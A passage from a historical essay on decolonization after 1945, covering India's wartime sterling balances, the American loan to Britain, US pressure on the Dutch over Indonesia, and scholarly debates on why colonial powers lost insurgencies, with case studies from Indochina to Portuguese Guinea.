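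In Indochina, French officials obeyed the Vichy government, which cooperated with Germany, and Japan left them in office until 9 March 1945, when its troops overthrew and imprisoned them. The north was already starving. Japan had taken most of the rice in the poor harvest years of 1943 and 1944, and Thomas gives half a million deaths as a conservative estimate. The Viet Minh, a communist-led movement that Ho Chi Minh had founded in 1941, took Hanoi when Japan surrendered. Japan had not trained the movement. It had an opportunity because no French government remained to stop it. Lawrence's theory of nationalist protest requires this kind of opportunity.

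The Japanese occupations ended colonial rule where they left behind a rival government with soldiers, as in Indonesia, Burma and Vietnam. Malaya had no nationalist government, and after three and a half years of occupation the British returned in September 1945 and ruled until 1957. The strongest armed group there, some 7,000 communist-led guerrillas who were mostly ethnic Chinese, had fought the Japanese, but most of them handed in their weapons that December. Malay leaders opposed a 1946 British plan to give Chinese and Indian residents more equal citizenship. The Philippines became independent in July 1946, but on a timetable the United States had set in 1934.

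### How India became Britain's creditor

Before the war, India's government had a foreign debt of over 4 billion rupees (about £300 million) and had to pay Britain about £30 million a year, according to *India's Sterling Assets*, an article by Krishna, an Indian economist of the time.

A financial settlement of early 1940 divided the cost of India's part in the war between Britain and India. Abreu's *India as a creditor* sets out the terms. India paid for its own local defence, plus a fixed £750,000 towards its troops overseas. Britain paid the full cost of extra troops raised for service abroad and of military stores for its forces in the Middle East. Nobody had planned for a war on India's own border. When one came, Britain bore most of the cost because Burma had been a separate colony since 1937, so the fighting there counted as service abroad.

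Britain paid in *sterling balances*, which were debts it owed to colonies and other countries, held as pounds in London. The government of India paid soldiers and suppliers in rupees. For every rupee spent on Britain's behalf, Britain credited the equivalent in pounds to the London account of the Reserve Bank of India, the colony's central bank. Sir John Anderson, the finance minister, gave parliament much the same explanation in June 1944 (Hansard, 1944). The Reserve Bank used these pounds as backing for new rupees. India could do little else with them, because Britain restricted their exchange for dollars, British factories were making weapons, and ships were scarce.

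Bank of England figures that Abreu reproduces show how the account grew:

| India's sterling account, September 1939 to March 1946 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 48 |
| British war spending in India | +1,301 |
| Surplus on trade and services | +554 |
| Other receipts | +40 |
| Buying back India's debt | −300 |
| Buying railways | −34 |
| Buying gold | −73 |
| Purchases in the dominions and the United States | −126 |
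| Other uses | −117 |
| Held at the end | 1,293 |

India had thus cleared most of its old debt by 1943, and it went on lending to Britain. Its sterling balance peaked at £1,321 million at the end of 1945. Hussain (2025), in *Decolonisation, Unstable Sovereignties and Development*, puts Britain's total sterling liabilities at that date at £3,567 million, up from £517 million in 1939, so Britain owed about 37 per cent of the total to India.

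Hussain describes India's balance as forced savings, and much of it came from poor Indians. The government issued money to buy goods and sent many of them to the army, so prices rose steeply for everyone else. In Bengal, rising prices, requisitions and the breakdown of the grain market led to a famine that killed some 3 million people by the end of 1944. British officials were slow to send relief, and Thomas thinks the famine utterly discredited British rule.

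Winston Churchill, prime minister since 1940, objected to running up hundreds of millions of pounds of debt to defend people who would then throw the British out. He wanted to present India with a counterclaim after the war. Leo Amery, the minister for India, compared this to telling a taxi driver that you don't intend to pay while he is taking you to a train your life depends on. Amery had the better case, because by March 1947, according to figures Abreu cites, India had spent £1,430 million on the shared defence bill and Britain £1,380 million.

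The debt removed one old reason for ruling India. London had long insisted on controlling Indian finance partly so that British holders of Indian bonds would receive their interest, and few of those bonds were now left. The debt gave India only limited power over Britain. In talks in February 1947 Britain offered to release £150 million over four years, while India wanted at least £100 million a year. An agreement signed on 14 August 1947, the day before independence, covered only six months and kept most of the money in a blocked account. By September 1951 India had run its balance down to £771 million, and the 1949 devaluation of the pound had cut the dollar value of the remainder by about 30 per cent.

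### The American loan

Britain also owed the United States money and needed to borrow more. During the war, Lend-Lease had provided American supplies without requiring cash, but the United States stopped it soon after Japan surrendered. Britain still had to buy food and raw materials in dollars while its export industries recovered.

The two governments signed a loan agreement on 6 December 1945, and it took effect on 15 July 1946. UK Government's *Financial Agreement* (1946) prints the terms. Britain could draw $3.75 billion until the end of 1951 and would then repay it in 50 annual instalments with 2 per cent interest. The standard formula for equal instalments gives the yearly payment:

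payment = *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Britain borrowed *P* = $3.75 billion at an interest rate of *r* = 0.02, to be repaid in *n* = 50 annual instalments, so it owed about $119 million a year. It could ask to skip a year's interest if its reserves were low and its overseas earnings over the previous five years had fallen short of the cost of its pre-war imports.

The loan's interest was low, but its conditions were much harder to meet. Within a year of the loan taking effect, Britain had to let countries that used the pound exchange what they earned from current trade for dollars or any other currency. It also promised to settle its wartime sterling balances by releasing some at once, releasing some in instalments from 1951, and reducing the rest as the creditors' contribution to the cost of the war. Britain could not use the loan to pay off debts to third countries, including India. According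 to Hussain, the American negotiators believed that Britain's creditors would write off about a third of the balances.

John Maynard Keynes, who had negotiated the loan, defended it in the House of Lords. *What's the Context* (2020), by British government historians, quotes him as saying that Americans had never accepted equal sacrifice among the allies, and then asking, "Indeed, have we ourselves?" Keynes had spent part of the war looking for ways to reduce Britain's debt to India.

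Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947, and holders of pounds rushed to change them into dollars. The government suspended convertibility after 37 days, in the week after India and Pakistan became independent. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, had already announced in February that Britain would leave India, so the crisis did not cause independence. But it shows how little money Britain had for the alternative, which was to send more troops and officials.

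### Could Britain still hold India by force?

In 1942, a month after the fall of Singapore, the British government sent a minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, to offer India self-government after the war. Hansard's *India Government Policy* records that Cripps later told parliament the offer had limited how long British control would last and let Indians decide the length. The Congress rejected the offer because it gave them too little immediately, and in August it demanded that Britain leave India at once. The government jailed the Congress's leaders. Crowds cut railways and telegraph lines across northern India, and the authorities suppressed them with more than 50 battalions that were in India because of the war.

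The Indian army changed greatly during the war. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *The INA and Independence*, a columnist's recollection of secret British files, the number of Indian officers rose from 450 to 12,000, and the other ranks grew from 150,000 men to 2.2 million. The new recruits came from all over the country and had grown up with the nationalist movement. One of the files contained a plan for evacuating British civilians from remote districts under escort. The plan suggests that officials took the possibility of a mutiny seriously, though it doesn't prove that they expected one.

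Their doubts became acute over the Indian National Army, or INA, which the Japanese had recruited from Indian prisoners captured in Malaya and Singapore. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former Congress president, took command of it in 1943. The INA achieved almost nothing in battle, and wartime censorship kept most Indians from hearing about it. In November 1945 the British put three of its officers on trial at the Red Fort in Delhi for waging war against the king. One was a Hindu, one a Muslim and one a Sikh, so the trial offended all three communities. Congress leaders who had opposed Bose's alliance with Japan joined the defence, and large crowds demonstrated in several cities.

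The court sentenced the three men to transportation for life. In January 1946 the commander-in-chief, Sir Claude Auchinleck, cancelled that punishment. He explained to his senior officers that enforcing it would have caused chaos in the country and probably mutiny in the army.

On 18 February 1946 naval ratings in Bombay went on strike over bad food, low pay and racial insults. Within days about 20,000 sailors had joined, on ships and in shore bases from Karachi to Calcutta. Workers in Bombay struck in sympathy, and more than 200 people died when troops and police fired on crowds. Congress and Muslim League politicians persuaded the sailors to surrender, because they expected to inherit these forces and wanted them to obey orders.

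The mutiny did not decide British policy. On 19 February, the day after the mutiny began, Attlee announced a mission of cabinet ministers to negotiate India's independence, but his cabinet had already agreed on the mission in January. The army as a whole still obeyed orders. Lord Wavell, the viceroy, reported unrest in some units, nearly all of them technical ones such as signals, and Auchinleck still thought most of the army sound. Officials concluded that they could use Indian troops for ordinary policing but could no longer assume that those troops would suppress another Congress revolt. After some 4,000 people died in violence between Hindus and Muslims in Calcutta in August 1946, officials also had to fear that the army would divide along religious lines.

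The only safe substitute was British troops, and Britain was sending its conscripts home. According to Papers Past's *Indian Policy Debated*, a newspaper report of Cripps's speech to the Commons on 5 March 1947, one alternative had been to strengthen British control considerably and reinforce the British troops, which would have required a firm decision to remain. Cripps thought this meant staying at least 15 to 20 years. He had a motive to make the alternative sound hopeless, because his party had promised Indian self-government, but his opponents did not provide the soldiers either.

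Attlee had set June 1948 as the latest date for leaving India. On 3 June 1947 the government adopted a plan to divide India between two states and brought the date forward to 15 August. Because Britain left in such haste, the two states became independent before their borders were published. Between 12 and 15 million people fled across the new borders, and most estimates of the dead range from several hundred thousand to over a million.

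Britain also lost its largest military reserve in Asia when India became independent. Indian regiments had put down the Iraqi revolt of 1920, and in 1945 and 1946 they held Java and southern Vietnam until the Dutch and French could return. Indian nationalists objected strongly to this use of Indian soldiers, and after 1947 no British government could order it.

### Indonesia and American pressure

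The Netherlands expected far more from the Dutch East Indies, its largest colony, than Britain did from India. A 1945 estimate put the colony's direct and indirect contribution before the war at nearly 14 per cent of Dutch national income. In April 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, warned his colleagues that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left the colony.

The Dutch therefore fought, although they no longer expected to restore the old colony. They wanted a federation of Indonesian states under Dutch supervision, in which friendly leaders on the outer islands would balance Sukarno's republic on Java. An offensive in July 1947 captured plantations and ports and won concessions from the republic. A second began on 18 December 1948. Dutch paratroopers took the republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and captured Sukarno and most of his government, but the republic's soldiers kept fighting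 as guerrillas across Java. The Dutch side's roughly 140,000 troops could hold little beyond the towns.

Until then, American policy had favoured the Dutch, whom Washington needed in Europe. This changed partly because the republic had crushed a communist uprising in September 1948, which made it look like a useful barrier to communism. *American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule* reports that George Kennan, a senior State Department planner, told his chief on the eve of the offensive that no issue in the struggle with Moscow was more crucial than Indonesia. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire and the release of the prisoners.

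Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, disputes the usual account that the United States then forced the Dutch out by threatening their Marshall aid, the American grants and loans for rebuilding western Europe. He points out that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 stopped a Dutch offensive. The United States did suspend new aid, but only the share meant for Indonesia. According to a summary of his article by the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre, Washington had already authorised $61 million of the $64 million in that share.

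He is right about December, but American pressure became more serious in the new year. Senator Owen Brewster proposed an amendment that would have stopped all Marshall aid to the Netherlands. Truman's administration opposed it, mainly because it endangered the whole aid bill, but also made a threat of its own. On 5 March 1949 its envoy Averell Harriman told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that the Netherlands could expect no American weapons until it settled with the Indonesians (Wiebes and Zeeman, *Stikker, Indonesië en het Noordatlantisch verdrag*, 1985).

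Stikker went to Washington to sign the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, and met the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, on 31 March. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Acheson's own account, records that he told Stikker American anger over Indonesia gravely endangered aid to the Netherlands. Without a settlement, he said, there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for Dutch arms. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the treaty, but at the end of the meeting he asked whether to give his speech at the signing in English or Dutch.

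Talks with the republic began on 14 April, ten days after he signed. The Dutch let its government return to Yogyakarta that summer and transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949, keeping only western New Guinea. The timing suggests that the threats mattered, though the Dutch government was already changing its mind. Hans Hirschfeld, an influential Dutch official, had argued early in 1949 that Dutch companies no longer needed Dutch rule to protect them if Indonesia guaranteed their property and let them send profits home. Indonesia accepted those terms at first and took over about 4.5 billion guilders of the colonial government's debt. The guerrillas had made the war expensive, and American pressure meant that continuing it could also harm Dutch interests in Europe.

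France escaped such treatment, partly because it held a permanent seat on the Security Council and could veto any resolution. Washington also valued it more as an ally. During the treaty negotiations, the Dutch supported France's demand that the alliance cover Algeria, and in return France helped them over Indonesia. Thomas judges that post-war American governments did more to preserve colonial systems than to destroy them.

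### Was 1945 the turning point?

In 1945 no European government thought it was ending its empire. Britain and France had long required colonies to fund themselves, but now began to spend more on them. A British act of 1945 set aside £120 million for colonial development over ten years, and France created an investment fund for its overseas territories in 1946. Officials planned schools, piped water and housing, and Britain recruited more officials than it had before the war. In the late 1940s and 1950s hundreds of thousands of Britons and Portuguese emigrated to countries with ties to their empires.

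Governments were also still willing to kill on a large scale. France put down an uprising in eastern Algeria in May 1945 and another in Madagascar in 1947. Thomas estimates that perhaps 100,000 people died in Madagascar, though some historians give much lower figures.

Britain's debts could be a reason to keep a colony as well as to leave one. Malaya earned dollars by selling rubber and tin, and the Gold Coast earned them by selling cocoa. The dollars went into a common reserve in London, which credited the colony with pounds. An independent India could demand its pounds back and spend them in America, but a colonial government took its instructions from London. Hussain reports that Britain's balances with West Africa more than doubled between 1947 and 1951, while those with Malaya nearly doubled. The dollar shortage that made India too expensive to hold by force therefore made these colonies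 more valuable to Britain, at least for a few years.

Thomas has two further objections to treating the war as the decisive cause. First, much of what weakened colonial rule predated the war, including the Congress campaigns, strikes, and the Depression's damage to trade between colonies and metropoles. Plans for colonial welfare also dated from the 1930s, and the war delayed them. Second, sub-Saharan Africa was mostly far from the fighting. Africans there suffered from forced labour, shortages and inflation, but neither officials nor most nationalists expected independence soon.

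Even so, he doesn't treat the war as just one cause among many. The First World War also raised hopes and then disappointed them, but British and French rule survived it, whereas by early 1942 the European powers had lost control of most of South-East Asia. The Second World War convincingly explains the end of colonial rule in Asia by 1949, where Japan had left armed successors behind or Britain could no longer count on its local army. It explains the end of colonial rule in Africa much less convincingly, since no colony south of the Sahara became independent in the eleven years after 1945, and most were still under European rule at the start of 1960.

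In those years many African politicians wanted something other than a separate state. Thomas and Thompson (2018) argue in *Rethinking Decolonization* that decolonization was open-ended, and that many of the demands people made on colonial governments did not require independence. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of the Ivory Coast entered the French parliament in 1945 and gave his name to the 1946 law that abolished forced labour in the colonies. He was still arguing for a federal union with France in 1958, two years before he became the first president of an independent Ivory Coast.

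## Colonial wars after 1945 and the spread of small arms

Houphouët-Boigny could argue for change from a seat in the French parliament, but in Indochina, Algeria, Malaya, Kenya and the Portuguese colonies, armed movements fought the colonial government. Colonial powers did far worse in these wars than in those they had fought before 1914. Many people attribute this to cheap automatic rifles, above all the Soviet AK-47. HistoryNet, a popular military history website, calls the AK-47 a "battlefield leveler" that helps poorly equipped fighters resist, and sometimes beat, the modern units of powerful nations. If that is right, colonial rule ended partly because colonized peoples obtained industrial weapons like those that had helped conquer them.

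### The record of 286 insurgencies

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 and records how each one ended for the *incumbent*, the government fighting the insurgents, whether colonial or domestic. Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it.

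The data include only wars that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, including at least 100 on each side. The rebels also had to fight as guerrillas, attacking in small mobile groups, avoiding open battle where they could and seeking the support of at least part of the population. The incumbent wins if it destroys the insurgent organisation or ends the war without making concessions. It draws if it grants some of the insurgents' demands, and loses if it grants all or nearly all of them or if the insurgents defeat it outright.

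The guerrilla rule excludes battles such as Omdurman in 1898, where a Sudanese army charged British and Egyptian troops across open ground. About 11,000 Sudanese died, compared with fewer than 50 soldiers on the other side. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) quotes the strategist Edward Katzenbach, who thought European troops had succeeded because their opponents chose to die "en masse, and in vain". Such tactics explain a good deal about the conquests, but they cannot explain Lyall and Wilson's figures, because the nineteenth-century rebels in their data were already guerrillas and still usually lost.

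Their coding also judges the outcome at the end of the war, so a colonial government that crushed a revolt can count as a winner even if it handed over power a few years later.

### The AK-47 came late

The sociologist Michael Mann made a more careful case that weapons mattered in *Incoherent Empire* (2003), a book about American power. He argued that cheap, durable arms such as the Kalashnikov and the portable rocket launcher have narrowed the gap between guerrillas and the armies of rich states, and that outside suppliers keep providing them.

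The spread of automatic rifles narrowed the gap in firepower between colonial soldiers and guerrillas, especially in ambushes. In the 1890s a colonial column might have a Maxim gun that fired some 500 rounds a minute, while a man with a flintlock musket fired two or three. An AK-47 holds 30 rounds, works when dirty and is accurate enough at 200 or 300 metres. A recruit can learn to use one in days, and at close range it makes him roughly the equal of the soldier he is shooting at. The soldier can still call on aircraft and artillery, but the guerrillas may have gone before they arrive.

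The Kalashnikov rifle reached most liberation movements too late to explain the end of colonial rule in most of Asia and much of Africa. The Soviet army adopted it in 1949, and mass production began at Izhevsk shortly after the first Soviet atomic test that August, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of C. J. Chivers's history of the weapon. For several years the Soviet Union kept the rifle largely for its own troops. China began to make a copy in 1956, and most liberation movements received theirs only in the 1960s. By the end of 1960, most of colonial Asia was independent, as were Morocco, Tunisia, Sudan, Ghana, Nigeria, the Congo and nearly all of French West and Equatorial Africa. The review also cites a United Nations calculation that small arms were the main weapons in 46 of the 49 major conflicts of the 1990s, but almost no formal colonial rule remained by then.

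Mann's argument does not depend on one model of rifle. The Second World War left tens of millions of firearms across Europe and Asia, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Malayan fighters used them. But earlier opponents of colonial rule also had guns, often good ones. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, bought repeating rifles through Sierra Leone, had his blacksmiths copy them and fought the French for about sixteen years before they captured him in 1898. The Boers of southern Africa carried modern German Mausers. Britain still defeated them between 1899 and 1902, but needed about 450,000 troops to do it. In 1921 the Rif fighters of northern Morocco took about 20,000 rifles and some artillery from a beaten Spanish army and held out for five more years.

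Ethiopia is the main exception. It defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896 with an army of around 100,000 men, most of whom had firearms. Its emperor could also raise taxes and feed and command an army of that size, which few other African rulers could do. In the other cases, good rifles made conquest slower and more expensive, and the colonial power paid the extra cost. After 1945, colonial powers were less often willing or able to pay it.

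### Armies that could not find their enemy

Lyall and Wilson blame the motor vehicle. A nineteenth-century column marched on foot, bought or seized part of its food locally, hired guides and porters, and camped near villages, so its officers learned a good deal about who lived there and who had recently left. After the First World War, armies increasingly travelled in lorries and armoured cars, brought their fuel and rations from depots, and slept in bases. They could destroy far more than their predecessors, but they met fewer of the people who knew where the insurgents were.

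This makes it harder to solve the *identification problem*, the difficulty of telling insurgents from the civilians they live among. When soldiers can identify insurgents, a villager who joins them takes a serious risk and one who stays home is fairly safe. When soldiers cannot, they arrest or shell people more or less at random, and staying home is nearly as dangerous as joining. Using more force then drives more villagers to join the insurgents, who may even offer some protection because they have weapons and some warning of raids.

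Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle in a state's army. The more mechanized the army, the less likely it was to win. States also did worse when they were foreign occupiers or the insurgents had outside support, while rough terrain made no reliable difference. They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, gathered better information and faced less violence than the heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division. The 4th was based around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home town, which may account for part of the difference.

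The larger difficulty is that armies acquired motor vehicles in the same decades in which mass parties grew up in the colonies and the Soviet Union began to support anticolonial movements. Richer states also had more vehicles and were often the ones fighting overseas. A statistical model can adjust for these factors only as far as researchers have measured them.

### What had changed around the wars

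Paul MacDonald thinks the fighting changed less than the political conditions around it. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), he re-examined the wars that Lyall and Wilson had studied, separating governments fighting on their own soil from colonial powers and other outsiders. The outsiders lost 16 per cent of their wars in the earlier period and 57 per cent in the later one. For domestic governments, the share rose from 11 to 27 per cent.

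Domestic governments also bought lorries after 1918, and their opponents also obtained automatic rifles. If these changes harmed all incumbents equally, they explain at most the 16 points by which domestic losses rose, and the other 25 points of the colonial increase need a different cause. Assuming equal harm favors MacDonald's argument. Soldiers who don't speak the local language depend more on informers, so a mechanized foreign army may lose more by staying in its vehicles than a domestic one does. A colonial government can also concede independence and go home, which counts as a loss in the data, while a domestic government facing revolutionaries usually has nowhere to go and fights on.

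MacDonald names four advantages that colonial powers had in the nineteenth century and later lost. They had strong political will, partly because voters had to sacrifice so little for the wars; other powers mostly left them alone; they could find local collaborators; and they could choose their battles. A governor in 1890 could postpone a campaign, leave a remote valley unconquered for ten years or accept a chief's nominal submission. His successor in 1955 had to guard plantations, railways, settlers and an entire frontier all at once.

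Together these advantages gave colonial governments time. The Netherlands fought in Aceh, in northern Sumatra, for more than thirty years after it invaded in 1873. It made serious mistakes, changed its methods more than once and eventually won. In Java after 1945, the Dutch had about four years, and for the last few months the United States was threatening to withhold arms from them.

MacDonald's account is persuasive about individual wars but harder to test across all of them. There are no polls of what voters in 1880 thought of colonial campaigns, and no records of how many chiefs were willing to cooperate. MacDonald therefore relies on proxies, countable facts that should vary with public opinion and local cooperation. These are weak evidence because almost anything that changed between the late nineteenth century and the mid-twentieth will correlate with colonial defeat, whether or not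 it caused any. The difference between colonial and domestic incumbents is better evidence, because it compares governments of the same period.

Larisa Deriglazova reached a similar conclusion to MacDonald's in *Great Powers, Small Wars*, which combines several databases of wars since 1945 with a detailed study of British decolonization. She found that economics, domestic politics and international pressures shaped what happened in the field more than military capacity did.

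### Unequal stakes

To explain why a rich state with a much larger army would give up, Mack starts from the fact that insurgents in a colony cannot invade the metropole. They therefore cannot force it to stop fighting, because even if they destroy every army sent against them, the government at home can raise another. But this also means that the metropole is never fighting for its survival, so its war is limited, while the war is close to total for the insurgents, who already have a foreign army in their country.

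A limited war has to compete for money and men with a government's other goals. Mack points out that it gets no automatic priority because the country's survival is not at stake. A quick victory avoids this problem, but if the war drags on, taxpayers, conscripts' families and rival politicians begin to ask what it is for. At the height of the American war in Vietnam, American troops there made up about 0.25 per cent of the US population. The 400,000 men France eventually sent to Algeria were a little under 1 per cent of the French population. By comparison, France mobilized about a fifth of its population in the First World War.

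The insurgents therefore need to keep fighting for longer than the metropole's voters and ministers will support the war. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

One objection is that the stakes were just as unequal in 1890. Mack answers that colonial armies then usually won quickly, and that quick success increased public support. He names two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion that ended in 1922, which were long and bitter and produced opposition in Britain. His explanation fits many campaigns, but Aceh and France's conquest of Algeria, which took decades, are harder to explain. Long colonial wars did not always wear down the colonial power in the nineteenth century. MacDonald's account helps explain this, because an army made up largely of local recruits, facing an enemy that no rival power supplied, could fight for a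 long time without demanding much sacrifice from people in the Netherlands or France.

Insurgents had also become better at sustaining long wars. During the 1930s Mao Zedong developed a method of protracted war in the Chinese countryside, in which a party controlled the army. Political officers served beside the military commanders, and the party collected taxes, ran courts and schools, and redistributed land in the areas it held. Villagers who depended on these services had reasons to provide food and information and to keep quiet when enemy soldiers came. Võ Nguyên Giáp in Vietnam and Amílcar Cabral in Portuguese Guinea adapted these ideas. Such movements took over the work that colonial states relied on headmen and clerks to do, which they could not have done with rifles alone.

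### Five wars compared

If cheap arms decided these wars, the best-armed insurgents should have come closest to independence and the worst-armed should have failed.

| War | Insurgents' main weapons | Outside help | Military result | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina, 1946–54 | Captured and home-made arms, then Chinese rifles and artillery | China, across the border | France lost the decisive battle | 1954 (Vietnam, divided) |
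| Malaya, 1948–60 | Arms left from the Second World War | Very little | Insurgents defeated | 1957 |
| Kenya, 1952–60 | Home-made guns, spears, knives | None | Insurgents defeated | 1963 |
| Algeria, 1954–62 | Mixed rifles and machine guns | Egypt, Tunisia, Morocco | Insurgents contained | 1962 |
| Portuguese Guinea, 1963–74 | Kalashnikovs, mortars, later anti-aircraft missiles | Soviet bloc, Cuba, Guinea | Insurgents ahead in the countryside | 1974 |

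All five colonies became independent, but insurgents carried Kalashnikovs in significant numbers only in Portuguese Guinea. The table covers famous wars, and revolts that failed quickly seldom become famous, so it is weak evidence of how often insurgents succeed. It does show that colonial rule ended in some colonies where the insurgents had hardly any guns.

#### Indochina

Arms mattered most in Indochina. Mack notes that France had held the country for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only about 15,000. By 1954 it had an expeditionary force of nearly 200,000 there and was losing.

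For the first three years, the Viet Minh fought with Japanese and French weapons, weapons bought abroad, and weapons made in jungle workshops. Many units did not have a rifle for every man. This equipment was enough to survive, but not to take a strongly held French position. Then Mao's armies won the Chinese civil war and reached the border at the end of 1949. Qiang Zhai reports in *China and the Vietnam Wars* (2000) that between April and September 1950 China delivered some 14,000 rifles and pistols, 1,700 machine guns and recoilless rifles, and about 60 artillery pieces. China also sent officers as advisers, and Viet Minh regiments crossed into China to train. That autumn the Viet Minh destroyed the French garrisons along the frontier road, and the supply route from China stayed open for the rest of the war.

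In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a valley near the border with Laos, and built a base that they could supply only by air. Giáp's Viet Minh troops dragged heavy guns over the mountains and dug them into the slopes above the valley, where French artillery could hardly hit them. Within about two weeks of opening fire in March 1954, they had closed the airstrip. The garrison surrendered on 7 May. Howitzers and anti-aircraft guns, which are expensive for guerrillas to buy, decided the battle. China, where the Communists had won the civil war in 1949, supplied them.

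According to Mack, the battle of Dien Bien Phu involved only about 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, though his total for those forces must include the Vietnamese troops on France's side. The United States was paying most of the cost of the war. France could have sent more men, but it had never sent conscripts to Indochina, and no government was going to start after Dien Bien Phu. Pierre Mendès France became prime minister in June on a promise to end the war within a month, and the armistice followed in July.

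#### Algeria

France sent well over a million conscripts to Algeria during the war, and it succeeded militarily. The National Liberation Front, or FLN, began its revolt on 1 November 1954 with a few hundred men, many carrying old rifles or hunting guns. Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956 and let the FLN train and store weapons on their territory. France responded in 1957 with an electrified fence along the Tunisian border, backed by minefields, radar and about 80,000 troops. FLN units that tried to break through in early 1958 lost thousands of men. After that, a well-equipped FLN army remained in Tunisia while the fighters inside Algeria ran short of ammunition.

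France also did much to solve the identification problem. General Jacques Massu's paratroopers broke the FLN's network in Algiers in 1957 through mass arrests and torture. In the countryside, army officers moved into villages to run clinics and schools and identify the residents, and the army forced about two million people into guarded settlements. By most counts, more Muslim Algerians were serving on the French side in 1960 than were fighting for the FLN. This is hard to reconcile with MacDonald's claim that collaborators were vanishing, although many had enlisted for the pay or out of fear.

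France still lost Algeria. When the war began, François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said that "the only negotiation is war". In March 1962 Charles de Gaulle's government conceded independence on terms that, as Mack notes, went beyond the rebels' first demands. About nine in ten French voters approved the settlement in a referendum. Mack attributes the reversal to the war's effects within France. Repression drove Algerians to support the FLN, so France sent more troops, and the war affected more families at home. News of torture turned some people against the war, but Mack thinks the burden on the French themselves caused more of the opposition, since most of them had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Vietnamese communists.

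In April 1961, four generals seized power in Algiers to keep Algeria French. Many conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal on their transistor radios and refused to obey the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. The army had contained the FLN, but part of its officer corps was now in revolt against the government, which was a greater danger to France than anything the FLN could do with its rifles.

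#### Malaya and Kenya

Britain won both of its largest colonial wars of the 1950s and left both countries soon afterwards.

In Malaya the communist guerrillas never had more than about 8,000 fighters at a time. Most of their weapons were British and Japanese ones they had hidden in 1945. China did not border Malaya, and almost nothing reached them from outside. About nine in ten guerrillas were ethnic Chinese, in a country where fewer than two people in five were, so most Malays did not want them to win. From 1950 the government moved around half a million people, most of them Chinese farmers living at the edge of the jungle, into fenced "New Villages". It issued identity cards and rationed food so tightly that guerrillas had to come close to the fences to eat. Police then had a reasonable idea of who belonged where, and informers could speak to them more safely. This took about 40,000 soldiers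 and 67,000 police, against a few thousand guerrillas.

Britain also needed local politicians whom voters would prefer to the communists, and those politicians wanted independence. An alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties under Tunku Abdul Rahman won 51 of the 52 elected seats in 1955. That December he met the communist leader, Chin Peng, who said his men would stop fighting if the elected government controlled its own security forces. Abdul Rahman rejected the communists' other terms but raised this one in London, where Britain agreed within weeks to independence by August 1957. Although the guerrillas lost, their war had strengthened Abdul Rahman's bargaining position with Britain.

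The rebels in Kenya, whom the British called Mau Mau, came mainly from the Kikuyu people and fought over land that white settlers had taken. No foreign state supplied them, and perhaps one fighter in ten had a factory-made gun. Others carried spears, long knives or guns made from water pipe, with a door bolt for a firing mechanism. Britain declared an emergency in October 1952. It forced more than a million Kikuyu into guarded villages, detained at least 80,000 people, often with great brutality, and hanged more than 1,000. By official count the security forces killed about 11,500 rebels, while 32 European settlers died. The capture of Dedan Kimathi, the best-known commander, in October 1956 effectively ended the fighting.

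Kenya became independent in December 1963 even though Britain had defeated the revolt there, so weapons cannot explain why colonial rule ended there. The settlers had expected it to last a long time. But in January 1960 the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, told a conference in London that Kenya would have majority rule. News that guards at the Hola detention camp had beaten eleven prisoners to death in March 1959 had badly embarrassed the government. Macleod later said that he had deliberately hurried independence in Africa because any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. A defeated revolt could still influence ministers, because it gave them some idea of what it would take to suppress another.

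#### Portuguese Guinea

The popular account of the Kalashnikov fits Portuguese Guinea better than the other four cases. Cabral's party, the PAIGC, began its war in January 1963 in a colony of about half a million people. The neighbouring Republic of Guinea, independent since 1958, gave the party bases. The Soviet Union and its allies sent rifles, mortars and rocket launchers, and Cuba sent advisers and doctors. Within a few years the party controlled much of the countryside, where it opened schools and people's shops. Portugal had over 30,000 troops there, several times the number of PAIGC fighters, but depended on aircraft to supply its posts and attack guerrillas in the open.

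In March 1973 the PAIGC began to use Soviet shoulder-fired missiles and brought down several aircraft in a few weeks. Portuguese pilots flew less often and higher, and isolated garrisons could no longer count on help. As at Dien Bien Phu, the decisive weapon was an anti-aircraft one supplied by a major communist state. But Portugal still held the colony's capital and main towns when officers overthrew the government in Lisbon in April 1974. Portugal then gave up Angola as well, where its army had been winning against three divided guerrilla movements.

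### What cheap arms could do

Small arms weakened colonial rule mainly by making it more expensive. It had been cheap because colonial subjects had poor weapons and no one to supply better ones. The 1890 ban on rifle imports had helped keep Africans poorly armed, but after 1945 the Soviet Union and China had strong reasons to arm colonial rebels. A few thousand guerrillas with ordinary infantry weapons could force a colonial power to field ten times as many men for years. A colony that had covered most of its own costs then required taxes and conscripts from Europe.

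But cheap arms rarely won battles against a prepared army, and a sufficiently ruthless colonial power could still crush a revolt that had no outside supplier. The number of guns insurgents held also does not reliably predict when a colony became independent. Most colonies in tropical Africa had no insurgency. Belgium's constitution allowed it to defend its colony, the Congo, only with volunteers. In January 1960, a year after riots in the Congo's capital, the Belgian government agreed to leave within six months, although nobody there had yet organised a guerrilla army.

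## When colonies ceased to be worth their cost, 1945–1968

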